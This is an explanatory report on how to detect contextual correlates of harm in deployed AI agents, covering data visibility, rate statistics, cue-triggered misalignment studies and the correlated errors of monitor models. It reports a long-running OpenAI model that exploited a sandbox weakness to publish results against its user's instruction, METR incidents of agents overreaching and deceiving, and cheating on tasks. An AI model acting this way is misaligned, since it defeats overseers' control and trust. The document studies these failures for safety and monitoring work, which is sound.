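# Detecting contextual correlates of failure in deployed AI agents

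## Agents, monitors and deployment context

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on files, websites or other software. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and maintain servers. An agent that does this work properly almost every time may still occasionally delete the wrong directory or send data to a stranger. These harmful actions may be slightly more common under one kind of instruction, with one set of tools, or for one customer. Such a condition is a contextual correlate of harm. Finding one mostly involves counting harmful actions and comparing how often they occur under different conditions. This is difficult because the people who see the harm, the people who know the conditions and the people who can compare thousands of deployments are usually different people.

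### One coding agent in many companies

The field has no agreed definition of "agent". *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges this and defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also requires the system to run in a loop and work out for itself how to complete the task. The loop matters for monitoring because it turns one request into a long series of actions that somebody may have to read.

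Coding agents meet both definitions and are the most common kind of agent. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its public API, which customers' programs use to send requests to the model.

Suppose a bank gives its programmers a coding agent. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer, and the bank is the deployer. A programmer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The agent opens some files, edits one, runs the tests, reads the error, edits again and stops. Everything from the programmer's first instruction to the agent's last action is one run. The trace is the stored log of the run. It contains the messages, the tool calls, their results and, if saved, the model's written reasoning.

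An observer may not have access to the whole trace. The record is the part of what happened that a given observer can see, and it may lack the context, the consequences or both. Coding agents often store their transcripts on the programmer's machine. As *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) points out, those files hold source code, file paths and prompts that may include passwords, so a bank, for example, has good reason not to share them. Agents that work inside automated build pipelines may leave no local transcript.

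A monitor is a person, a program or a model that reads records and flags suspected harmful actions. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. A better model may interpret the records more accurately, but it cannot use information they don't contain.

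### The kinds of context and who sees them

The deployment context of a run consists of all the conditions that the agent did not create itself. The table shows roughly what these are for the bank's coding agent. The system prompt, in the first row, is the set of standing instructions sent to the model with the user's request.

| Kind of context | Example | What the deployer has | What the developer has |
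|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | System prompt, rule files in the code repository | Writes most of them | The text that reaches the model, if it keeps it |
| User | A programmer, her team, her experience | Usually knows the person | An account |
| Task | Repairing a test, moving a database | Knows the purpose, often without a label for it | Has to infer it from the text |
| Tools | Command line, web access, payment system | Chooses them and can check what they did | The calls the model asked for and the results sent back to it |
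| Environment | Test machine or live server, permissions, network | Controls it | Little beyond what the prompts mention |
| Time | Date, hour, place in a long session | Has it | Has the time of each request |
| Model version | Release, effort setting | Knows which model it called | Also knows what changed between releases |

Two companies can use the same model under very different conditions. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) describes project rule files that contain security rules, test requirements and deployment guidance, and it recommends that companies set an agent's permitted tools and cost budget before it starts. The rate of harm could depend on each of these choices.

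The boundary between an agent and its context depends partly on who is drawing it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) separate system factors, which stay the same across uses, from contextual factors, namely the task, the tools and the information the agent works with, though they warn that the line can blur. In their example, a support agent bases its advice on a customer's order history and falls back on generic advice whenever a rate limit blocks access to that history. They count the system prompt as a system factor, which suits an investigator studying one product. A developer comparing thousands of companies sees a different system prompt at each, so for that comparison the prompt belongs with the context.

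How much the developer sees depends on how the deployer reaches the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the developer logs the input, output, time, session and account of every model call, but cannot observe the machine the agent runs on or the agent's effects on the outside world. This may overstate what the developer sees. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions, so it analysed API customers' tool calls one at a time. It could follow a session from start to finish only in Claude Code, its own coding agent. It also could not tell whether the financial trades in its sample were actually executed, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. It therefore had to guess whether a run was a test or real, which is among the most important pieces of context.

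A developer does not necessarily keep all the data it sees. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company now keeps no conversation content by default, except for certain models and for features that need storage. When customers use the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, any retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Some corporate users of Claude Code have a stricter arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Zero data retention*. The company stores none of their prompts or responses after returning the answer, unless the law requires it or a session breaks the usage rules. It may keep a flagged session for up to two years.

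CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had dropped mandatory storage for its strongest models in response to objections from business customers, so retention is not a fixed feature of powerful systems. Flagged sessions are an exception, but a store that contains only those has harmful runs without the harmless ones, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

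The deployer's position is close to the reverse. In its guide to monitoring Claude Code, Anthropic explains how a company can export its own record of every session, including the user, organisation, model and tool names, and add labels for team or department. The company can also tag each session with the code repository, which only its own systems receive because Anthropic's telemetry drops that tag. But the export hides the text of prompts and responses and the details of tool calls unless an administrator switches them on. A bank that keeps the default settings therefore has a good record of the context but little detail about what the agent did. Even the context can be incomplete, because when staff call the agent from a shared channel, it works under the organisation's identity and the user fields no longer show who asked.

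According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically and requires deployers to retain the logs they control. A deployer therefore has logs and knows the context in which the system runs, but it can compare only its own runs.

People outside both companies may see only the harm an agent causes. Chocron and colleagues describe a badly configured price-checking agent that overloads another firm's servers. The firm can see the traffic but cannot tell which account, or even which developer's model, is generating it. Similarly, in the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. The source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

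### What makes a context a correlate

Write C for some feature of the context, such as "the agent can log in to a live server". C is a contextual correlate of harm when

P(harm | C) ≠ P(harm | not C),

that is, when the probability that a run contains a harmful action differs between runs with the feature and runs without it. The difference can go either way, and a context in which the agent behaves unusually well is a correlate too. The definition concerns rates over many runs and has nothing to say about any particular one.

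It also leaves open whether C causes the harm. For example, runs at night might go wrong more often only because companies schedule their largest and most hazardous jobs then. Finding out whether C is a cause takes further work, but a monitor can use the correlation to decide which runs to check more closely even if C is not one.

A correlate is usually much more weakly associated with failure than a trigger is. If context C is a trigger that works every time, P(harm | C) equals 1, and a tester who reproduces C sees the failure on the first attempt. If the probability under C is instead 3 in 10,000, three times the ordinary rate, a tester who reproduces C a hundred times has about a 97% chance of seeing no harm, and may well report that the context is safe.

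The literature on monitoring also uses "context" in a second sense, which is easy to confuse with the first. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* concerns harm that can be recognised only by considering several individually innocent instructions or actions together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally distinguishes a single message that realises a harmful intent from messages that do so only in combination. Such harm is hard to detect. On the first paper's 50 agent tasks, the best off-the-shelf models distinguished malicious from benign intent with at most 86% accuracy. But the evidence is all in one sequence of steps, so a perfect monitor would find it by reading that sequence. Detecting a contextual correlate requires comparing runs, because even if the monitor judged every run correctly, its verdicts would reveal nothing about C until someone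 sorted them by context.

### The running example

Take 1,000,000 runs of the coding agent across all the companies that use it. The scale is not fanciful. In a later analysis of who uses Claude Code and how, Anthropic drew on about 400,000 interactive sessions from some 235,000 people over seven months. Of the million runs, 10,000 take place in context C, and the counts come out like this:

| | Harm | No harm | All runs | Harm per 10,000 runs |
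|---|---|---|---|---|
| In C | 3 | 9,997 | 10,000 | 3.00 |
| Outside C | 99 | 989,901 | 990,000 | 1.00 |
| Total | 102 | 999,898 | 1,000,000 | 1.02 |

Two measures compare the first two rows. The risk difference is the rate inside the context minus the rate outside it, or 3 − 1 = 2 harmful runs per 10,000. The risk ratio is the rate inside divided by the rate outside, or 3 / 1 = 3. Both are correct, but a tripled rate sounds alarming while two extra incidents in 10,000 runs sounds like noise. The difference measures the additional harm, which is two more harmful runs over the 10,000 runs in C than the ordinary rate would produce. The ratio is the better guide to whether the agent behaves differently in C, since it does not shrink merely because harm is rare everywhere.

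The bottom row is the one that most people watch, and it hardly moves. If p is the share of runs that take place in C and RR is the risk ratio, then

overall rate = rate outside C × (1 + p × (RR − 1)).

With p = 0.01 and RR = 3, the bracket equals 1.02, so the overall rate is 1.02 per 10,000 instead of 1.00. A risk ratio of 10 would raise it only to 1.09. If half of all runs had taken place in C, the same tripling would have doubled the overall rate, a change large enough to notice.

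A dependence is weak if it is hard to detect, which can happen for any of three reasons. The effect may be small, as when the rate is 1.1 per 10,000 in one half of the runs and 1.0 in the other. The context may be rare, so that its runs barely affect the average. Or the harm may be rare, so that even a common context contains few harmful runs. In the example, the context and the harm are both rare, and the tripling is based on only three harmful runs. One run fewer or more would change the ratio to 2 or 4.

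Privacy precautions make rare contexts even harder to find. *Tracing the Messy Middle* recommends a minimum group size for every published figure, so that no figure points to an individual. Anthropic excluded from its study any cluster of activity with too few tool calls or too few customers, and notes that the study will therefore miss tasks that only a few customers perform. Both rules are sensible, but they also hide C if C is a single unusual customer.

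Detecting C depends on whether the record includes the context, whether there are enough runs, and whether anyone compares C with the rest. If C is access to a live server, the bank can look it up, but the developer, who has most of the million runs to compare, probably cannot. C produced three harmful runs where the ordinary rate would have produced one, which is weak evidence. A developer with a tenth of the traffic would have only 1,000 runs in C and would most likely see no harm there. Even when every number in the table has been recorded, the difference can go unnoticed for a year if the people in charge watch only the overall rate of 1.02.

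## Known failures that depend on context

The counts in the running example are fictional. Researchers have measured real models behaving worse under some conditions than others, mostly by scoring single answers to test prompts. Companies have also described failures by deployed agents, though usually without saying how many runs succeeded.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, writes worse code when the prompt mentions a subject that the Chinese government considers sensitive. DeepSeek released the model for anyone to download in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the raw model so that filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the answers.

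CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, followed by a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers used 121 versions of this phrase, including an empty one. None was relevant to the tasks, so an unbiased model would have written equally secure code with all of them. They sent every combination of task and phrase five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

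When the prompt had no added context, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%; the risk ratio is 1.43 and the risk difference is 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike reports that mentioning Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure. The model also refused 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan in its reasoning. Refusals contain no code to judge, and CrowdStrike does not explain how it counted them when it calculated the vulnerability rates.

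A second language model judged each answer on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a human annotator scored 85 randomly selected answers, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. That is good enough for a rough comparison, but the sample would contain, on average, fewer than one answer from any given version of the prompt. It therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the judge was equally accurate on code for Tibet.

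The headline result also uses only a fraction of the 30,250 answers. Each version has 250 answers, from 50 tasks repeated five times, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers. The baseline has about 48 if it also comes from a single version. If the answers were independent and CrowdStrike had picked this comparison in advance, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in thirty.

Uren (2025), in the Lawfare newsletter *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike cherry-picked this example rather than choosing it in advance. The report gives a rate for one very specific customer but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or the rest of Tibet, and he assumes that those rates were less bad. The objection has force, because with 120 versions to compare against the baseline, a few gaps this large would appear by chance, so the results would need a correction for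 multiple comparisons. CrowdStrike states that several additions had statistically significant effects, but it publishes neither its test nor a table of rates.

CrowdStrike probably has the data to answer him. Its lists contain twelve general settings (one blank), nine political or geographical additions (one blank) and thirteen named organisations. Combining the first two lists gives 108 versions, and adding the named organisations brings the total to exactly 121. If CrowdStrike built its prompts this way, it has 3,000 answers that mention Tibet, and an average over those would be much harder to dismiss than one result from 250 answers.

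CrowdStrike's earlier figures do not match its November report. Two months before that report, The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* relayed CrowdStrike results first published in the Washington Post. About 23% of ordinary answers were insecure or faulty, compared with over 42% for projects linked to the Islamic State. The November report includes the Islamic State among its additions but gives no rate for it. It says sensitive topics raise the rate by at most 50%, whereas a rise from 23% to 42% is more than 80%. The tasks, the scoring or the selection of results must have changed in between.

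CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code on purpose. It tentatively suggests that training the model to uphold "core socialist values", as Chinese law requires of AI services, taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association then affected its work in general. The Decoder mentions another possible explanation, that the training data contains fewer good programming sources from regions such as Tibet.

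At least one attempt to reproduce the result has failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes how two participants in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tried two of the most prominent triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers each. The triggers made no noticeable difference, either on the 1-to-5 scoring or on yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. The participants then ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security test set that grades code by static analysis instead of a language model's judgement, and again found no noticeable difference.

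The replication is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it looks. With 100 answers per condition, a real rise from 19% to 27% would reach conventional statistical significance less than a third of the time. The replication also judged about 85% of the baseline answers vulnerable, and a 43% relative increase from there would exceed 100%. One reader suspected that the tasks were too hard or the grader too strict, but looked through the answers and concluded that DeepSeek was writing insecure code nearly all the time. The replicators warn that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that they have no security background. The effect may be real and the replication too small to detect it, or the effect may depend on the tasks and the judge. Repeating the test with CrowdStrike's original prompts could distinguish between these explanations, but CrowdStrike has published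 only examples of its tasks.

Less charged information about the user seems to matter less. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models programming problems and a description of the developer they were helping. The 18 descriptions varied in nationality, gender and experience. Across more than 35,000 programs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved on average 1.54 percentage points fewer problems with a description than without one. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B improved by 3.4 to 5.7% with all 18 descriptions. Since every description helped, the most likely explanation is that the model benefits from having a description in the prompt, whoever it is about. Security flaws did not vary systematically with the description.

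Given the opposite signs, a contextual correlate of failure found in one model may be absent or reversed in the next. People who monitor agents therefore cannot assume that a list of risky contexts still applies after a deployer changes models.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

The mechanism CrowdStrike suspects is called emergent misalignment. Researchers can produce it at will by finetuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues finetuned a model on coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

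Developers have several ways to suppress this, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three of them. The first is to mix the bad examples with a larger number of benign ones. The second is to finetune the model on benign examples afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behaviour look acceptable or requested, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit.

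The standard test had eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?". Other models scored 100 answers to each. The mitigations mostly worked on this test. The researchers then asked the questions again with a cue that resembled the bad training examples. For instance, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes and harmless recipes for other food was asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for dilution, later finetuning and a variant of the third approach in which the user's request presents the insecure code as teaching material.

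| Training | Model | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | Question mentions the sea, fishing or seafood | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | System prompt asks for the answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of helpful chat | GPT-4o | Same system prompt | About 0.1% | 0.41% |
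| Insecure code, requested for teaching purposes | GPT-4.1 | Question framed as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The most striking result is in the second row, where GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of its finetuning data was insecure code. A developer who relied on those questions would have concluded that 10% benign data was enough to prevent misalignment. The cue was a request to format the answer as a Python string, which an ordinary programmer might make. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly, with 31.2% misaligned answers under the cue for the 20% mix.

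The third row is the paper's closest example of a weak dependence. Later finetuning removed most of the misbehaviour even with the cue present. The remaining 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three separately trained models), and the misbehaviour was concentrated in two of the questions. There were even fewer bad answers without the cue, a rate the paper gives as 0.1% in one place and 0% in another. Dubiński and colleagues already knew which cue to try, and otherwise would have had no reason to separate those few bad answers from the rest.

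The effect does not appear in every model, either. GPT-4o was trained on the same teaching-purposes data as the GPT-4.1 model in the last row, but it gave misaligned answers to only 0.3% of the questions framed as class material.

Inoculation prompting produced the least predictable cues. In one experiment, the bad data was a set of 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without inoculation, models that received a question in that format gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so when tested without a system prompt, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates, as did some prompts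 that shared only a few words with the original. Results varied widely across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, so a cue that has no effect on one copy of a model may trigger the failure in another.

Two changes made inoculated models less sensitive to such cues. The first was to train a model on bad answers it had written itself, which is closer to how companies run reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts. For GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers, this reduced misalignment under the original inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%, and harmless or opposite prompts no longer triggered it. The second was to include written reasoning in the training data. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a misalignment rate of 3.1% when trained with reasoning and 18.4% when trained without it.

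All of these results come from what the researchers themselves describe as a toy setting. They put the fault in, knew what it looked like and wrote cues to match. They did not test full reinforcement learning, and they scored chat answers rather than the actions of agents. For a case closer to real training, they point to MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied models that had learned to cheat on tasks in a production-like pipeline at Anthropic. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. The relevant context was whether the model was chatting or working as an agent, so nobody had to guess an obscure phrase to find it.

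The experiments show that CrowdStrike's explanation for DeepSeek-R1 is possible, and they suggest a way to test it. The models of Dubiński and colleagues misbehaved on all sorts of topics when given the right cue. If DeepSeek-R1 has the same problem, mentioning Tibet should also produce bad medical advice or lies about unrelated facts. CrowdStrike looked only at code and refusals, so its data cannot show whether the cause is emergent misalignment or a narrower fault.

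### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that nobody had planted. They occurred in a general-purpose model that OpenAI built to work on its own for very long periods, and which had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave a limited group of its staff monitored access to the model, and paused access after the model did things that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught.

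Run length was the most obvious difference between the evaluations and actual use. OpenAI had designed many of its controls around single actions, while this model could work for hours, days or weeks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. This model often kept trying, and in one case it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together got past a security check.

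Conflicting instructions also contributed to failures. In one run, the model was trying to improve on a public record for training a small language model quickly. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the task's instructions told it to submit them to a public code repository. The model followed the task's instructions, spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, and published its work. Earlier models faced the same conflict and gave up on the public submission. This happened in an internal capability evaluation, so a test did expose the behaviour, but it was not one of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether the model was safe to deploy.

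OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. This is the clearest contextual correlate in the account, because length is a condition of the run rather than a new ability of the model. OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better and reports that it then stayed aligned for longer.

Run length would correlate with failure even if the agent forgot nothing. Suppose each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, however long the agent has been working. A run of 20 actions then has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing a harmful one, and a run of 2,000 actions has about a 1 in 50 chance. Testing whether the agent gets worse over time therefore requires comparing the rate per action early and late in a run, as well as the rate per run.

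OpenAI's account gives no count of runs, harmful or otherwise, so it cannot support either comparison. The model and the length of its runs also changed at the same time. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much of the trouble came from long runs and how much from a more persistent model that would have pushed against its limits in short runs too.

OpenAI turned the observed failures into new evaluations and found that models that improved on these also behaved more safely in production. It also reran the model with new safeguards in a small set of the environments where it had misbehaved. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that such replays are imperfect. The model may not repeat the misaligned action, because its behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not rebuild every environment exactly. A replay that goes well may therefore mean only that the model happened to behave that time.

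### What incident collections record

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases like OpenAI's in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide this). Twenty-five incidents involve both. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

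The collection is useful for learning what agents do when they go wrong, but much less useful for learning under which conditions they do it, because of where the incidents come from. Eighteen are from METR's own capability evaluations, where staff found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept those that looked most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 are from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Companies shared the other two anonymously.

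Thirteen incidents involve a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. That number depends on how much Anthropic chose to publish about the model, so it is not evidence that the model misbehaves more than others. METR warns that public material often contains very little information about an incident, and that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or notice.

Contextual details are incomplete for the same reason. Ezell and colleagues list many contextual problems that can contribute to an incident. A task can be ambiguous, conflict with another instruction or come with too small a budget. The agent may have more permissions than it needs, or be unable to see a tool's error messages. A web page it relies on may be wrong or malicious. OpenAI's public submission involved two conflicting sets of instructions and a weakness in the sandbox.

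To recognise such causes, an investigator needs the user's prompts, the content the agent read and the state of its tools before, during and after the incident. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to name the exact model version, the tools with their versions, and the permissions each required. In 2025, they found that the main public databases record none of the activity logs, system details or tool information needed for this. Two of them, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, draw on news articles.

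Entries in incident monitors can lack detail. The OECD monitor's entry on the CrowdStrike experiment, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), has a machine-written summary that names the groups whose mention made the code worse. The summary omits the model version, the number of prompts and the fact that the names appeared in the system prompt. A reader might also mistake the experiment for an accident, although no customer received the code.

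Even official disclosures can omit the relevant context. In the EchoLeak case, a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could identify the email as a contextual factor, but Microsoft has not published enough about the assistant's filters for outsiders to determine why they failed. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since full logs contain private data and can help other attackers. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping complete ones for investigators.

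Better reports would help to explain single incidents, but a collection of incidents, like a store of flagged sessions, still lacks the harmless runs needed to calculate a rate. For example, 30 of 40 incidents might involve access to a live server. Incidents would then be more common in runs with such access than in runs without it if a tenth of all runs had access, but less common if nine tenths did. The harmless runs could come from the ordinary logs that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep for an initial period. They also propose keeping logs for longer in settings where incidents are more likely. That makes sense for investigations, but harmless runs from safer settings would disappear first, so anyone who calculates rates from the remaining logs has to compare runs from the same period.

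### Elicited effects and ordinary use

The effects in this evidence are strongest where researchers did the most to produce them. Dubiński and colleagues put bad examples into the training data and then supplied matching cues, which raised the share of misaligned answers from almost zero to more than a fifth. CrowdStrike did not modify its model but chose political triggers, a bias it calls somewhat easy to anticipate, and reported a risk ratio of 1.43 that others have yet to reproduce. Gupta and colleagues added everyday details about the user and found that correctness changed by a few percentage points, with no clear pattern in security.

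Results like these establish that an irrelevant phrase can change a model's behaviour, and that good results on standard questions do not rule this out. They don't measure how often such phrases occur in real work or how much harm they cause there. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the same problem for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. They argue that evaluations demonstrate behaviour that may never occur in real settings, and that current incident monitoring is not good enough to show whether it does. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which makes it even harder to estimate a failure rate in deployment from test results.

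The published evidence on ordinary use consists mostly of incidents. OpenAI and METR describe agents that failed under identifiable conditions, but neither gives the rate of harmful actions inside and outside those conditions. Without those rates, we can't confirm or rule out a small difference like the one in the running example from these accounts.

Experiments of the current size would not settle the question either. CrowdStrike's 250 answers per version were enough to detect a difference of eight percentage points, if the difference was real, but 250 runs of the bank's coding agent in context C would most likely include no harmful ones. Even 30,250 runs in that context, as many as CrowdStrike's total number of prompts, would produce only about nine harmful runs, compared with three at the ordinary rate.

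## What two observers of the same record can learn

Larger samples help only someone who can tell which runs took place in context C. Another precaution is to have a second observer, such as an outside auditor or a monitor model, reread the developer's records. One can reasonably argue that this will add little. A record that omits either the harm or the context may not show that one depends on the other. Developers fix the failures they notice, so the remaining failures are mostly ones that don't show up in the record. The monitor is also probably a language model much like the developer's own, or like the agent, so it will tend to overlook the same things.

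### Two worlds with one record

Imagine two worlds in which half of all runs take place in context C. In World A, the agent causes harm in 1% of runs, whatever the context. In World B, it causes harm in 2% of the runs in C and never elsewhere. On average, 10,000 runs look like this:

| | Harm in C | No harm in C | Harm outside C | No harm outside C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 50 | 4,950 | 50 | 4,950 |
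| World B | 100 | 4,900 | 0 | 5,000 |

An observer with the full table can soon tell which world they are in. A single harmful run outside C rules out World B. If the first ten harmful runs all fall inside C, the observer is almost certainly in World B, because World A would produce that pattern only 1 time in 1,024.

Suppose the records omit the context. Both worlds have 100 harmful runs and 9,900 harmless ones. If the runs are independent and a harmful run looks the same in both worlds, every possible sequence of records is equally probable in World A and World B. Even with a million such records, neither a statistician nor any future model could tell the two worlds apart better than chance.

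Deleting the record of the harm and keeping the context has the same effect, as does keeping both in separate files that nobody can join. A bank may have a complete list of sessions that used its live server, and its incident desk may have a complete list of damaged databases. Without a run identifier or a time to link them, the two lists are consistent with either world.

Information theory has a general result about this. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average, in bits, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Let W be the world we are in, E the events themselves (the context and harm of every run), R the record and M the monitor's report. If each of these depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, so that W → E → R → M, then

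I(W; M) ≤ I(W; R) ≤ I(W; E).

By the data processing inequality, processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its origin. With the context deleted, I(W; R) is zero, so the monitor's report contains no information about W either. Combining the monitor's conclusions with the developer's doesn't help, because that is only more processing of R.

The arrows are an assumption, however. A monitor that has watched the same agent at another company has information about W that did not come through this record. Real records also usually keep some trace of the context, unlike a table with the context column deleted. If C is access to a live server, the server's name may still appear in the agent's commands.

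Suppose a word appears in 90% of the runs in C and 10% of the others, and is otherwise unrelated to harm. In World A, the harm rate is 1% with or without the word. In World B, it is 1.8% with the word and 0.2% without it, so an observer who sorts the runs by this word can distinguish the worlds again. If both worlds are equally likely initially, a fully labelled run provides about 0.003 bits of information about W, and the word preserves slightly less than half of that. A word that appears in 60% of the runs in C and 40% of the others preserves only about 2%.

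The inequality holds, but whether it rules out a discovery depends on what is left in the text. A developer with no context labels may still have good proxies for the context there, unless a privacy filter has removed them.

### The failures left after repair

Repairing faults that are visible in the record leaves fewer for a second observer to find. Suppose an agent has 100 faults, 50 of which leave visible signs in the record, and the developer finds and repairs 40 of those 50. Of the 60 faults that remain, 50 leave no visible signs. A monitor that also catches 80% of visible faults would have found 40 of the original 100, but will find on average only 8 of the remaining 60. If it catches exactly the same faults as the developer did, it will find none.

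In experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, safety training corrected a model's behaviour in chat-like tests but left much of the misalignment in some agentic ones. Anyone who repeated only the chat tests would have found nothing wrong.

But a developer may leave a known fault unrepaired because the repair is expensive or makes the agent less useful. Each new model version can also bring faults that nobody has had time to notice.

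A more important weakness is that repairs depend on what the developer examined, which may be much less than the whole record. If the developer in the running example watches only the overall rate, the tripled rate in C will persist through years of repairs. The selection argument is therefore strong against a monitor that repeats the developer's checks, but much weaker against one that runs new checks.

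### Models that make the same mistakes

Much evidence suggests that language models share errors, although nearly all of it comes from tests with short questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

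The rate was even higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper takes as a sign that the collective "knows" the answer. That is too generous, since at least one of 15 people guessing at random on a four-option test would be right about as often.

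Random choice is also a low baseline in the leaderboard study. Some wrong answers are plausible to everyone, and an error in the answer key causes all the good models to be marked wrong together. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common.

A monitor usually has no answer key, and neither did the nine judge models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). They marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, using only their own knowledge. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked as right 71% of the answers from a small model of its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often (51% against 41%) on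 multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent observers. If k observers have an average error correlation ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human labellers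 disagreed, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

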